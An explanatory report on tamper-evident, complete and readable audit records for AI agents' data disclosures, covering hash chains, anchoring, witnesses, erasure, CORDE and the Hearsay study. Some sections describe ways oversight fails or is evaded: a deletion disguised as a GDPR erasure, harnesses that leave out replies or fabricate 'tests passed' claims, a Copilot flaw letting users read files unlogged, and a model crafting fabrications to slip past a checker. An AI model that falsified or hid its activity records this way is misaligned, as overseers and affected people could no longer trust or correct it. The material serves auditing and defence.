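The double bar means that the two values are joined before hashing. The operator publishes Rₜ and a pointer to the previous value on a public blockchain, a ledger that many independent computers share. If someone removes an entire batch, the next batch's pointer no longer matches anything. The operator does not put the events themselves on the blockchain.

The researchers tested the system mostly on invented workloads of up to 10,000 tool calls. They made four kinds of change at ten places in a 10,000-event log and ran the checker with different parts of the system switched on. Plain logging detected none of the changes. The hash chain detected every reordering and 90 per cent of edits and deletions, missing only those to the final event because no later event contains its hash. Adding Merkle trees raised detection of edits and deletions to 100 per cent. Only the full system,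 with anchoring, detected conflicting versions, and it detected all of them. There were no false alarms.

These results mostly confirm that the software does what its design predicts. The simulated forger apparently did not recompute the later hashes, since a chain with recomputed hashes would have passed. The tree exposes a change to the last event only if the forger can't also replace the stored tree. Bindschaedler and colleagues acknowledge that detecting that the end of a log was cut off after a takeover requires a copy of the log on another machine.

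Recording an event took a median of 48 microseconds and used 512 bytes, compared with 20 microseconds and 272 bytes for plain logging. Preparing a batch for the blockchain took about 30 milliseconds, but a working system could do this in the background. On 38 events from real coding-agent runs, the full system added about 14 microseconds per event. These delays would not noticeably slow an agent that waits a second for a web service.

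Khan and Kumar K S ran a larger test on real data. Their filtered log of coding sessions, also a hash chain, took up 20 per cent as much space as the raw transcripts, and their software could check about 126,000 events a second.

Anchoring 100,000 events in batches of 100 would cost about $2.30. The researchers measured the computing work on a test network and multiplied it by assumed prices for a "layer 2" network, which bundles transactions before settling them on the Ethereum blockchain. Publishing directly on Ethereum would cost $6,885. Smaller batches cost more but leave fewer recent events that an intruder could still rewrite. At one event a second, batches of 100 leave up to 100 seconds of events exposed, while batches of 10 leave up to 10 seconds and cost $22.95.

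A personal agent works in bursts, so these intervals don't suit it. At eight entries per errand, a batch of 100 would take more than twelve errands to fill, and the booking might stay unanchored for weeks. Closing the batch when the errand ends would be better, and would cost about a quarter of a cent at the same prices.

The paper also reports that the Flight Recorder's records are easier to search than plain logs. In one invented incident, a text search of plain logs returned 79 matches for safety checks and 13 for an act of delegation, with only one relevant match in each case. Searching the Flight Recorder's named fields found only the right event each time. The comparison favors the new system because the researchers planted the incidents and chose the queries themselves. Any log with well-chosen fields would do about as well, even without hashes.

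Bindschaedler and colleagues state that their system does not aim for completeness. It protects events that reach the recorder but can't reveal those that never did. Even a perfect seal can't correct an entry that was false when the recorder wrote it.

### Whom the reader has to trust

Write-once storage requires the reader to trust whoever runs it. Sharif recommends having someone other than the agent's operator run it, such as a compliance team or an outside auditor, and comparing the protected copy with the working copy hourly or daily. Bindschaedler and colleagues consider write-once storage with a hash chain sufficient for internal audits. The combination is less convincing to an employee in a dispute with their employer if the employer's compliance team keeps the protected copy.

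A timestamping service signs a hash together with the current time. It never receives the record, so the reader only has to trust the service's key and clock. The signature proves that the hash existed by then, but not that there was only one version, because the employer could get timestamps for two different roots and show each reader the one that fits. Sharif estimates that a request takes 50 to 200 milliseconds, so it makes sense to timestamp roots rather than single entries.

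A transparency log is a public list, usually run by a third party, that should only ever grow. Readers can look for conflicting roots in it, but Laurie and colleagues concede that a dishonest operator could show different lists to different people, and that readers must therefore treat the log as a trusted third party.

Witnesses reduce the need for that trust. They are independent parties that check that entries have only been added to a log, never changed or removed, as transparency.dev's *Can I Get a Witness Network* explains. Under the specification *tlog cosignature*, each witness signs the log's latest state after checking it, and readers can require signatures from several witnesses before they accept a proof. The log's operator would then need several witnesses' help to deceive them. According to Sigstore's *Rekor v2*, witnessing is built into the new version of Rekor, a public log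 of software signatures.

With a public blockchain, readers have to trust that the network will keep running and won't reverse old transactions, but the two sides of a dispute don't need to have agreed on a middleman beforehand. Readers also have to know which account belongs to the employer, which could otherwise publish a different version of the record under each of two accounts. Only the root is public, so if the employer loses or withholds the entries, readers can prove that a record existed but can't read it.

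Publishing after each errand also reduces the user's privacy. The blockchain permanently shows which account published a root and when, so anyone who links the account to the user can see when the agent was at work. A company that serves many users could instead combine their roots into one tree every hour and publish only that tree's root. With 1,000 users, each proof would need ten more hashes.

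For a personal agent, a log with witnesses is probably the better choice. The developer can build the log's address and the witnesses' keys into the software before any dispute arises, which removes the main reason for using a blockchain. Bindschaedler and colleagues did not test the alternatives, so there are no measured costs to compare with the $2.30.

### Opening three entries out of a thousand

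An auditor who investigates three entries should not have to receive the other 997. The Flight Recorder therefore encrypts the content of each event with its own key, which it derives in two steps:

batch key = HKDF(master secret, batch number)

entry key = HKDF(batch key, entry number)

HKDF is a standard function for making new keys from an old one. The operator gives the auditor three entry keys. The auditor decrypts the three texts, checks that each matches the hash in its record, and checks the records against the anchored root. The auditor can't use the three keys to work out the batch key or any other entry's key, because HKDF can't be run backwards.

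Schneier and Kelsey described a similar scheme in 1998 that mixed each entry's type into its key. The trusted machine decided which types a reader could see. A reader who asked for an entry under a false type got a key that didn't work.

Bindschaedler and colleagues point out that their scheme works only if the audit is cooperative. If a court orders the operator to hand over a batch key, the recipient can derive all the entry keys in that batch, so a dispute about one disclosure could expose 100 entries. Handing over the master secret would expose every entry. The researchers suggest that future versions could use zero-knowledge proofs to show that an event complied with a policy without revealing the event's content.

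A simpler improvement would be to generate a separate random key for each entry. This takes 32 bytes per entry, or 32 kilobytes for a thousand. A court could still order the operator to produce every key, but keys produced under a narrower order wouldn't open the entries it didn't cover, and the operator couldn't produce keys it had already destroyed.

### Erasing part of a sealed record

People may have a legal right to have their data erased, but a gap in a sealed record looks like tampering to a checker. Suppose the partner asks the employer to erase all of the partner's data. Entry 4 contains the partner's phone number and three items about the user.

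In Sharif's draft, the operator has 30 days from a request to replace the entry with a placeholder, called a tombstone, that keeps the same identifier, time and link to the previous entry. The tombstone also records that the operator deleted the entry, when, and on what legal ground. Its hash doesn't match the one in entry 5, so the operator also stores the original entry's hash in the tombstone, and checking software accepts that hash instead.

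The placeholder removes too much, including the tool's name and the server's address, so the user can no longer find out from entry 4 that the clinic has their insurance number. If the original entry included a hash of its full content, Sharif recommends keeping that hash as proof that the content existed. Someone who knows the user's details could then use the hash to confirm a guess at the partner's number.

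Destroying an encryption key makes the encrypted text unreadable but leaves it in place, so every hash in the chain still matches. In the Flight Recorder, the time and the tool's name remain visible. If each of the four values in entry 4 had its own key, the employer could erase the partner's number and leave the user's three items readable.

The Flight Recorder's current keys do not allow this, because anyone with the batch key can derive an entry's key again even after the operator deletes it. Bindschaedler and colleagues therefore say the operator must destroy or replace the batch key. But the batch key is derived from the master secret, so by the same reasoning the operator must also destroy the master secret, after re-encrypting everything it wants to keep. Random keys would avoid the problem if the operator also deleted them from its backups. An auditor who has already decrypted the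 entry will still have the text.

It is uncertain whether the law treats unreadable text as erased. Bindschaedler and colleagues say this depends on the jurisdiction, how long the operator keeps data, and whether the remaining details still point to a person. An entry such as "phone number of Person B, sent to Elm Road Clinic" may well point to one.

### A deletion disguised as an erasure

Suppose now that nobody has asked for anything to be erased, and the employer wants to hide that its agent sent the insurer a diagnosis. Under Sharif's format, an employee with write access could do it in three steps:

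1. Copy the hash of entry 6, which is stored in entry 7.
2. Replace entry 6 with a placeholder that gives the GDPR's right to erasure as the reason.
3. Put the copied hash in the placeholder.

The placeholder doesn't match entry 7, but the stored hash does, so a checker accepts the record. Anchoring doesn't help, because no other entry has changed and a summary hash lodged with an outside party years ago still matches. If the original entry had a signature, the placeholder keeps it, but nobody can check it any more because it covers the deleted text.

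The format does not require the operator to identify who asked for the erasure or to show that anyone did. The reader can tell that an entry existed at that time but must trust the employee about what kind it was. The chain relies on the hash of the original entry, so no later entry protects the placeholder's text. The employee could change the stated reason afterward without breaking the chain.

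Destroying a key would hide less. The content of entry 6 would be unreadable, but the record would still show, for example, a call to the insurer's agent at 09:16, and the user could ask the insurer what it received. The reader couldn't tell whether the employer had destroyed the key at someone's request, destroyed it to hide something, or lost it.

Crosby and Wallach's tree offers a partial defence, which they call safe deletion. The recorder marks each entry as it writes it, for example as "disclosed to an outsider, keep", and includes the marks in the hashes up to the root. The operator can later delete unmarked entries and prove that it deleted nothing else. In one trial the researchers deleted 98 per cent of a log of four million events and could still prove that the deletion followed the rule. Safe deletion suits routine expiry, such as clearing old records of what the agent only read,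 but not the partner's request, which concerns a marked entry and arrives after the recorder has fixed the marks.

A signed authorisation would let checking software distinguish requested erasures from tampering. Before accepting a placeholder or a missing key, the software would look for a signed statement that identifies the entry by its hash, lists the values to erase, and gives the reason and date. Someone who can't write to the log would sign the statement, and the recorder would add it as a new entry, protected by the chain and the next anchor. The employee in the example could still delete entry 6 but couldn't produce the signature, so the software would report tampering.

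The protection depends on who signs the authorisation for an erasure. A signature from the employer's data protection officer stops a rogue employee but not a determined employer. The person whose data it is would be a better signatory. The partner would sign to have the phone number erased, while the user, whose diagnosis went to the insurer, would have no reason to authorise erasing the evidence. Many people described in a record have no signing key and have never heard of the agent, so an outside body, such as an auditor, would have to confirm that their requests were real. The authorisation should also identify the requester by a code rather than a name. Otherwise, the record of the erasure would become personal data that someone could ask to have erased.

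## Making the record complete and true when it is written

Hash chains and signatures can't reveal a disclosure that the harness never logged, or an entry that was false when the harness wrote it. To find either fault, a checker needs a second account of the run from a source that the harness does not control.

### File accesses missing from Microsoft's audit log

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that can read the documents in a company's Microsoft account. Each time it opens one, the company's audit log should record the access and the employee it was for. On 4 July 2025 Zack Korman, chief technology officer of the security company Pistachio, noticed that Copilot sometimes summarised a file without leaving that entry. In Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You*, he says he found the flaw by accident, when he was trying to trigger log entries to test a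 feature his company was building and some never appeared. He then found that users could cause the gap on purpose, so an employee about to join a competitor could have read confidential files through Copilot without the audit log recording it.

Korman reported the flaw at once. Microsoft began trying to reproduce it on 7 July, and by 10 July Copilot's behaviour had changed. On 2 August the company told him that a full fix would arrive on 17 August and that he could publish from the 18th. It rated the flaw "important". It did not assign a CVE number, the public identifier that security teams use to track flaws, because it reserved those for "critical" flaws in services it updates itself. On 14 August Microsoft told him it had no plans to inform customers. heise online's *AI assistant* notes that Michael Bargury, the founder of an AI start-up, had described the flaw before Korman did, at the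 Black Hat security conference in August 2024.

OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Flaw Enables Undetectable Access to Sensitive Files* (2025), a machine-written entry in an incident database, mentions no specific harm. This is weak evidence that no harm occurred, because an investigator would have needed the missing log entries to find any.

A fix can also fail later. Datadog Security Labs' *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) reports that four kinds of administrative change in Microsoft's product for building agents left no log entry, although Microsoft's documentation listed them as logged. They included removing an agent's login requirement and switching off the recording of its conversations. Datadog reported the problem on 2 September 2025 and confirmed in October that all four were being logged. By 13 November, two were no longer being logged. In March 2026, Microsoft said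 its engineers could not reproduce the fault, but Datadog still found the logging inconsistent.

Entries can also disappear when several processes write to one log file at the same time, as could happen when an agent runs several subtasks at once. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) reports losses of 9.66 per cent of entries with two writers and 31.32 per cent with eight. Letting only one process write at a time and forcing each entry onto the disk cut the losses to zero in the tests, but made each write take about 4.5 times as long. Software reading the log also skipped damaged lines without a warning.

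### Six places to put a recorder

An operating system can keep an audit trail that the audited program cannot change. In *Ring-0 by Default*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue that agents on developers' machines have taken over many of an operating system's jobs without that protection and write their own audit logs. According to *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026), most agents log to a simple file that a malicious tool can overwrite.

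Moving the log out of the agent's reach stops the agent from overwriting it, but the recorder can still log only what passes through it. The table compares six places to put the recorder, using the booking errand as the example.

| Where the recorder sits | What it can record | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own report | The model's stated reason, and whatever the model chooses to mention | Anything the model leaves out or gets wrong, and whether the data arrived |
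| The harness | The user's request, approvals, tool calls, and everything sent to the model | Searches that run on the provider's servers, traffic from programs the agent starts, and its own faults |
| A gateway on the network path | The destination and time of every request that passes through, and the contents if the gateway can decrypt them | Traffic by any other route, the user's purpose, and which document the data came from |
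| The operating system | Programs started, files opened or changed, and connections made | The meaning of the data, the contents of encrypted traffic, and anything on other machines |
| The tool's side | Exactly what the clinic received | Disclosures to anyone else, and attempts that never arrived |
| The model provider | Every prompt and reply, and searches on its own servers | Whether the harness carried out a tool call, and what the clinic received |

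No single place can record the whole errand. Only the harness can connect the partner's phone number to the user's request and the approval screen. If the web search runs on the provider's servers, a gateway on the user's side never handles the query. The provider's copy of the query can fill that gap, unless the customer has chosen a zero data retention agreement.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) divides the work by role. Developers build the logging, the organisation that deploys the agent protects the log, and whoever runs the layer coordinating several agents keeps their records consistent. Private users would have to act as the deployer themselves, and few could protect a log from the software that writes it.

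*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) gives an invented case in which three records are enough to test a claim. A law firm claims that a person approves every external email from its agent. The agent's log shows that someone clicked a confirmation in the chat window before an email to a press address. The mail gateway's log shows that the email went out. But the firm's authorisation server, which issues the permissions that count under the firm's policy, has no record of a permission for that email. If the server's log is complete, this one email disproves the claim.

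Proving the claim would be harder, because the firm would have to show that its records captured every external email. For another email in the example, the agent's log lists no permission and the server's log for that hour is lost, so Zhao calls the result undecidable. Even when all the records agree, they cannot rule out an email that no system recorded.

Sharif's draft format, the Agent Audit Trail, also covers who should write the log. It ranks agents from L0 to L4 by how well others can verify their identity. At L0 and L1, where no outside authority vouches for the agent, the agent may write its own log and should declare that it does. From L2 upwards, an independent component should write the log, such as a gateway, an external monitor, or a separate process that intercepts the agent's actions. The component must identify itself in each record and should sign with its own key. Sharif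 reasons that such a component has no incentive to leave anything out. That is plausible for a gateway run by another company, but an employer that wants to hide a disclosure may also run the gateway.

### What readers can tell from a harness's own record

*Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested how far someone who was not present at a run can rely on the harness's account of it. A language model first read the source code of 16 agent frameworks, including OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI, to judge whether each kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. The model quoted the lines behind each verdict and found no such record in any of the 16. Thirteen had nothing of the kind, and three had only an append-only log written by the framework itself. A model from another company also found none and agreed on 15 of the 16 verdicts. The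 audit did not cover products without public source code, such as Claude Code.

The researchers then gave aider, a coding agent, a hash chain and made its harness write false records. In 14 runs the harness left out the model's reply, and in the other 14 it added a claim the model never made, that the tests had passed. The hash chain passed its own check in all 28 runs.

Another harness produced gaps without any interference. SWE-agent, a widely used coding agent, accepts one tool call per reply. When a model sent several at once, SWE-agent rejected the reply, prompted the model for a single call, and saved neither the reply nor the rejection. It also dropped calls that contained an argument it didn't accept. With GPT-5.5 as the model, the saved records lacked tool calls in 19 of 28 runs, and 37 of 412 calls were missing. SWE-agent had rejected nearly all of the missing calls, so they probably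 never reached a tool. In a disclosure record, such gaps would hide attempts to send data rather than completed disclosures, but an auditor would still want to know that an agent had tried to send a diagnosis to the wrong company.

Dai and colleagues tested whether readers notice when a record is false. They altered one place in each of 115 records and gave the altered and original versions to separate readers, who did not know which version they had. The readers were three language models and 20 volunteers. Three volunteers judged each record by majority vote.

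| Reader | Altered records flagged | Clean records flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Human majority | 37% | 10% |

Claude Sonnet 5 was the best at telling altered records from clean ones, yet it missed half of the altered ones. Gemini caught more, mainly because it flagged so many records, including two in five of the clean ones.

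Omissions were even harder to detect. The researchers asked two of the models whether aider's records were faithful. Of the 14 records with a missing reply, Claude called 7 unfaithful and DeepSeek 8. But Claude also rejected 5 of 13 honest records, and DeepSeek 11 of 14, so neither could tell an omission from an honest record. Newer models may be better at spotting a sentence that doesn't fit, but they would still struggle with an omission that leaves the rest of the record consistent, because they wouldn't have the evidence.

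The records still helped the three models find what had gone wrong with the code. They identified the fault in 74 to 91 per cent of runs, compared with 17 per cent or less when they had only the final code. The models were much worse at judging their own evidence. Each had to quote the passages behind its answer and say which of them rested on something other than the agent's own words. All three overstated the share that did, by 18 to 55 percentage points. An auditor who asks a model whether a disclosure record is well supported may therefore get an overconfident answer.

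### Comparing two records in both directions

Dai and colleagues' remedy is a second record, called a ledger, written outside the harness. A harness has to call the model and act on its surroundings, so the ledger collects entries at both points. A proxy (a program that relays traffic) logs every request to the model and every reply. Another recorder logs each program that starts, its exit code (the number that shows whether the program succeeded), and each file that changes. The harness cannot add to the ledger and can reach the model only through the proxy.

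Software then compares the two records. Anything found only in the ledger is an omission from the harness's record, and anything found only in the harness's record is a fabrication or a changed passage. The researchers call the search for fabrications and changes the reverse check. If they had used this method on the booking errand, the first comparison would find a model reply about the partner's phone number that the harness had left out. The reverse check would find a reply that the harness had invented, such as "The clinic says it needs an emergency contact."

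Harnesses also write text that never reaches the model, such as their own error messages, and the reverse check has to ignore it. The software therefore needs a short set of rules for each record format and a list of exemptions. The check will flag accurate records as false if the list is too short and miss fabrications if it is too long.

In the cleanest test, the researchers fixed the rules and exemptions before creating any records. They ran three harnesses with GPT-5.5 to produce 84 clean records, then made 66 altered copies. The two comparisons found 64 of the 66 alterations, and the reverse check raised no false alarms on the clean records. The search for omissions flagged 15 of the clean records, all for tool calls that SWE-agent really had dropped.

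A broader test covered five record formats and 115 altered records from runs with DeepSeek's model. The software found 109 of the alterations, but its false-alarm rate is harder to interpret. With only the exemptions the researchers had named beforehand, the reverse check flagged 37 of the 115 clean records. With the full list it flagged one, but the researchers had written part of that list after reading these records. Most of the 37 were flagged because the last tool result of a run never goes back to the model, so the ledger had no copy of it. The 84-run test is better evidence for a low false-alarm rate. When the researchers later added the other two harnesses under the same fixed rules, the reverse check flagged none of their 56 clean records either. An operator with a new harness should still expect many false alarms until it has worked out the exemptions.

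Dai and colleagues also gave a model the rules and the ledger and asked it to add fabrications that the check would miss. In the first of two rounds, the model found a gap, which the researchers closed by changing one line. All 50 attempts in the second round failed. The stricter check wrongly flagged 2 of 21 clean records from one harness.

The method depends on the operator being honest, because whoever runs the ledger can rewrite it. One check is to compare the ledger with the model provider's own copies of the calls. The researchers downloaded these copies for all 708 model calls from the 84 runs, and every one matched the ledger exactly. In the later runs with the other two harnesses, the provider returned copies of only 426 of 584 calls, but all 426 matched.

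A harness could also give the model the same false information it writes in the record, so the provider's copy would contain it too. In 14 further runs, Dai and colleagues made a harness report failed tests as passed to both the model and the record. Eleven of those runs had a failed test, and in all 11 the exit code revealed the false report. Similarly, a personal agent's harness could report a booking as failed when the clinic has received the form. Only a recorder on the network path or at the clinic could reveal that.

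All of these runs were coding tasks of at most seven minutes, with synthetic data and no personal information. In the 84 runs, the harness had no network connection except to the model, so the study did not test a recorder on messages to booking tools or insurers, where a personal agent would need one.

The ledger also holds the full text, so it has the privacy risks of any full-content log and needs at least as much storage as the records it checks. Dai and colleagues did not try keyed hashes, but these could probably replace the full text because the comparison checks for exact matches. Both recorders would have to split the text in the same places.

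### Writing the entry before the data leaves

If the harness sends the clinic's form and crashes before writing the log entry, the clinic has the insurance number but the record doesn't include the disclosure. If the harness writes the entry before sending the form, a crash leaves at worst an entry with no outcome, and the user can ask the clinic whether the form arrived.

In Sharif's format, every record has a field showing whether the recorder wrote it before, during or after the action. When a policy check blocks an action or refers it to a person, the entry for that decision must come first, because a later entry can't prove that the check happened in time. For systems that are high-risk under the EU AI Act, the recorder must also write an entry before any payment, delegation or action that changes something outside the agent, such as sending a message. A second entry then gives the outcome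 and should refer to the first. For an ordinary booking, the draft allows the entry at any stage. If a crash leaves a gap, the agent must record the gap when it resumes.

A harness that ignores these rules can still send the form and label a late entry as an early one. CORDE, the protected-hardware system that records each disclosure in full, builds the order into the process that releases data. It runs the agent and the model in a confidential virtual machine, an environment whose memory the processor protects from the computer's owner. The provider therefore can't read the prompts, so sending the referral letter to the model is no longer a disclosure. The log, which Shiina and colleagues call the ledger service, runs in a separate protected environment.

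For the clinic's booking form, the sequence would be:

1. Before sending any data, the user's app asks the protected environment to identify its software. The processor signs the answer, and the app compares it with the version that the user or an auditor has approved. This is called remote attestation. The app also notes the public key of the log that the agent will use.
2. The user's request arrives encrypted. CORDE marks it, and everything computed from it, as this user's data.
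3. The model asks to submit the form. CORDE prepares the entry, including the exact contents and the recipient, and sends it to the log.
4. The log stores the entry permanently, gives it the next number in the user's own series, and sends back a confirmation.
5. CORDE now releases the form, once only, after checking that the destination matches the entry. Without the confirmation it sends nothing.

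The log's key guards against conflicting versions of the record. A provider could run two logs on the same approved software, and both would pass an ordinary attestation check. In CORDE, each running copy of the agent is tied to one log and must provide that log's key when asked. The user's app accepts records only if their signatures trace back to the key it saved in step 1. If the provider moves a saved conversation to another machine, the log releases the decryption key only to approved software tied to the same log.

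Numbering the entries lets the user check that none is missing. When the user asks for the record, the log signs the latest number, say 14, along with a random value that the user's app has just supplied. The app then checks that it has entries 1 to 14. The random value prevents the provider from replaying an answer from when there were only 12 entries.

Shiina and colleagues tested CORDE on AppWorld, a set of tasks that use simulated services such as Amazon and Spotify. They ran 723 tasks with and without the log. The average task took 154.34 seconds with the log and 153.66 without, a difference of 0.44 per cent. That difference is small partly because the model was slow. Logging took 0.8 seconds per task, which would add nearly 3 per cent to a 30-second task. The agent made the same tool calls with and without the log. It completed only 13 per cent of the tasks either way, which the researchers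 attribute to the model and its set-up.

The server that ran the simulated services kept its own list of the requests it received, and all 13,402 matched entries in the log one to one, including the tool names and the data sent. When the researchers deliberately made the log fail, CORDE held back the tool calls and the messages to the provider that depended on it. These results are good evidence that the ordering works, though the same team ran the agent, the log and the services.

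### What CORDE takes on trust

The guarantee depends on the processor, its firmware and the hardware maker's signatures. Someone who breaks into the protected memory can read the data without creating an entry. Shiina and colleagues also exclude attacks that infer data from timing. Users have to review the software themselves or trust someone who has. A checking program inspects much of the agent's code for other ways data could leave, but the researchers assume that the software running the model doesn't send anything elsewhere.

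CORDE assumes that the provider will avoid misconduct that users could detect, because it fears losing customers. CORDE doesn't prevent such misconduct. For example, a provider could log a disclosure to itself in encrypted form, so that the user would see an entry but couldn't read it. The assumption is more reasonable for a large company with a reputation than for an unknown one.

What recipients do with the data afterwards is out of scope, as it is for any recorder on the sender's side.

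An agent that refuses to send without a log entry also stops working when the log fails. CORDE's log runs on three machines and keeps working if one fails. If more fail at once, users may lose access to their old records. They would get an error rather than a record that looks complete, but they still couldn't find out what the agent had disclosed.

### An acceptance test

An operator can test a recorder before the agent handles anyone's real data. The test below combines Dai and colleagues' two-way comparison with the failure tests used on CORDE.

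1. **Plant marked data.** Invent a user and a partner whose details appear nowhere else. Put one phone number in the calendar, another in the agent's memory and a third in its standing instructions, so that the number that gets out shows where the agent found it. Include an unusual diagnosis that a reader will recognise in a summary.
2. **Run tasks that use every exit.** The agent should fill in a form, search the web, send an email, delegate to another agent and use a remembered fact. Some runs should include several tool calls at once, a rejected call and a crash halfway through, because these are the conditions in which logs have lost entries.
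3. **Collect the outside copies.** Build stand-ins for the clinic, the insurer and the search company that save everything they receive. Download the model provider's stored copies as well, if it keeps any.
4. **Reconcile in both directions.** Every item that arrived needs an entry with the right recipient and categories of data. Every entry marked as delivered needs a matching arrival. Software can compare the form fields, but a person should read the summaries, since the agent may have reworded the diagnosis.
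5. **Make the log fail.** Disconnect it, fill its disk, and withhold its confirmation, in separate runs. Then check the stand-ins, not the agent's final message, to confirm that nothing arrived. If the operator counts the model provider as a recipient, prompts must stop too.

The stand-ins are necessary because a real clinic is unlikely to share its logs for a test. They can't show what a real clinic does with the data or whether the agent would behave differently when dealing with one.

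The number of disclosures in the test also matters. A recorder that randomly misses one disclosure in a hundred would pass a test with 30 disclosures about 74 per cent of the time (0.99³⁰ ≈ 0.74), but a test with 300 only about 5 per cent of the time. However, faults are rarely random. SWE-agent dropped calls only in particular situations, so a thousand runs without those situations would not have revealed the problem. Varying the tasks is therefore at least as useful as adding more of them.

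The operator should repeat the test after each update to the model, the harness or a tool. SWE-agent dropped some calls because GPT-5.5 added an argument that the harness didn't accept, so a new model can cause gaps in the record even if the recorder hasn't changed.

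## Showing people what was done with their data

A complete, tamper-evident record doesn't help a user who never opens it or can't understand it. Most of the records described so far suit auditors, but the user needs something much shorter. The partner, whose phone number went to the clinic, may also need an answer but have no record to open.

### What an assistant's user can see

Users can most easily find a list of connections. *Privacy Considerations with AI Tools*, a guide by the US digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), explains that most software has a settings page, under a name such as "Integrations" or "Linked Apps", where users can see which outside tools have access and cut them off. EFF last reviewed the guide in August 2026. Such a list could show the user that the agent can reach the clinic's booking tool, but not that the tool received their partner's number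 on Thursday.

Finding out what leaves the device is harder. Apple's Siri and Google's Gemini on Pixel phones handle some requests locally and send others to a server. If the documentation is unclear, EFF suggests disconnecting from the internet and trying the feature again, since a feature that still works is probably local. This test is sensible, but it can't show what the assistant sent last week. Microsoft's Copilot probably processes data online even in the desktop versions of Word and Excel, so a document's text may end up on Microsoft's servers.

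Private modes can leave users with less evidence than the company has. A temporary chat doesn't appear in the user's history, but according to EFF, Google keeps it for 72 hours, and OpenAI and Anthropic keep it for 30 days. Jarin and colleagues found that memory pages are also incomplete. Exporting a chat history helps only if the file includes the agent's tool calls and the data in them.

Employers can get closer to a real record. The Microsoft 365 audit log in which Korman found gaps is one example, but it serves the company that pays for the account. If Copilot summarises an employee's sick note for a colleague, the employee has to ask the employer to find out who saw it. Security certifications can also favour business customers. EFF warns that they help in judging how a company handles those customers' data but don't always apply to its consumer products.

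EFF's advice is to check settings, research companies and limit what one shares. It doesn't point readers to any list of past disclosures. The guide doesn't cover every product's features, but someone who followed all of it still wouldn't know who has the partner's number.

### What Estonians find when they look

Estonia has run a national access log, the Data Tracker, since 2017. Anyone who logs in to the state portal can use it to see who has looked them up in government registers. According to the Information System Authority's *Data tracker*, each register's owner must build its own connection to the tracker in a common format, so the log covers only the registers whose owners have done so.

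Three years after the tracker's launch, at most a third of people had ever used it to check who had viewed their data. In a 2020 survey by the pollster Kantar Emor, 43 per cent didn't know they could check, and another 24 per cent knew but had never done it. The survey is cited in Blumenfeldt (2023), *Avaliku teenuse Andmejälgija kasutamise kogemused tervishoiuasutuse töötajate näitel*, a University of Tartu thesis on health workers' experience of the tracker.

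The portal is popular, so the login is probably not what deters people. In 2025 some 700,000 people, about half the population, made 7.4 million visits, according to the Information System Authority's *State Portal eesti.ee*. People evidently visit the portal to get something done. Private users most often came for prescriptions, sick-leave certificates and European health insurance cards. The published figures don't show how many opened the tracker.

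People who do check who has viewed their data sometimes find misuse. Kuutma (2024), who works at Estonia's data protection authority, writes in *Mis saab, kui arstid teevad uudishimupäringuid?* that the authority receives a fairly large number of complaints every year from patients who discovered that a health worker they didn't know had viewed their data. Kuutma divides the complaints into mistaken look-ups and look-ups out of curiosity. An unfamiliar name can also have an innocent explanation, such as a nurse covering for a colleague on holiday.

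The tracker has also exposed a fault in the government's own software. People found entries they couldn't explain, such as access by a doctor when they hadn't had a recent appointment. ERR News' *State systems illegally passing around personal data on massive scale* traces such entries to automatic queries that passed on personal data illegally. One person ERR quotes says the tracker revealed that many institutions' systems used only the broader type of query. No individual had done anything unusual, so looking for nosy employees would not have uncovered the fault.

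The entries contain little detail. *Tracking personal data usage in Estonian information systems*, a University of Tartu thesis proposal, lists three things the tracker doesn't show: which data fields someone queried, whether that was a system or a particular employee, and why. Plantera writes in *With the data tracker, visibility prevents misuse* that the log shows the purpose of each access, but Blumenfeldt also reports that it doesn't give exact reasons and that this confuses people. A reader who sees only that a hospital opened their file has to write to the hospital to find out whether to worry.

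Volume is also a problem. Estonia's population register alone handles about 887,000 queries about people a day, according to *Rahvastikuregister*, a page by the software company Nortal. If each query concerns one person, that is roughly 230 a year for each of the country's 1.4 million or so residents. Banks checking customers' identities are among the heaviest users. Somebody has to decide which of those entries deserve attention, as they would when an agent makes hundreds of tool calls in a single errand.

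### What people object to

An account could list first the disclosures that people are least likely to accept. In *It's My Agent, Not Me*, Guo, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 169 people in the United States to judge messages that revealed private information in 60 invented situations. Each situation had nine versions of the message, combining three levels of detail with three levels of identifiability. In one situation, somebody tells a mutual friend how a survivor of domestic violence is doing. The versions range from one that mentions "a friend" with a healthier routine to one that names Emily, the park where she jogs and the support group she attended.

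The researchers assigned each participant to be the sender, the recipient or, if the message was about a third person, that person. They told half the groups that the sender had written the message and the other half that the sender's AI agent would send it automatically. Participants then marked each version as acceptable or not, which produced 14,850 ratings.

Using an agent did not significantly change how willing people were to accept disclosures overall, but it made them more sensitive to names and other identifiers. When people imagined sharing their own news themselves, adding their identity made no clear difference. When an agent would share it, they accepted the fully identifiable versions less often, by about 24 percentage points for the two less detailed ones. Recipients reacted similarly, and they also became more willing to accept detailed messages about a third person as long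 as nobody could tell who it was.

Identifiers mattered most when the information was about someone else. The researchers' model estimates acceptance of anonymous messages about other people at just over 70 per cent. For fully identifiable messages, the estimate is 25 per cent among participants with a fairly low need for privacy and 15 per cent among those with a fairly high need.

These results suggest that an interface should first show entries in which the agent identified someone, especially someone other than the user. However, the results come from hypothetical messages between people, and Guo and colleagues chose situations that already broke ordinary privacy norms. Some tasks require a name, such as booking a clinic appointment, so listing every name first would make the partner's phone number hard to find among entries that nobody minds. The order should also depend on whether the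 task needed the item.

A fixed ranking won't suit everyone. Two participants in the same role who judged the same situation agreed on only 59 per cent of the versions, compared with 50 per cent if they had answered at random. Even one person's judgements varied a lot between situations, so Guo and colleagues warn against relying on a stored profile of the user. The ranking should be a starting point that the user can change for a particular contact or task.

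### Alerts, summaries and histories

Users can stop a disclosure only if an alert appears before the data is sent, but such alerts interrupt them. At GAAP's rate of 1.5 questions per task, someone who gave an agent ten tasks a day would get about 15 questions and would probably start approving them without reading. AudAgent's live display avoids the interruptions, but the user has to be watching it.

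A summary at the end of a task comes too late to prevent a disclosure, but the user still remembers what they asked for and can judge whether, for example, a clinic needed their phone number. A weekly digest saves the user time, but by then they have lost that context. Emailing the digest also gives the email provider a list of the week's disclosures.

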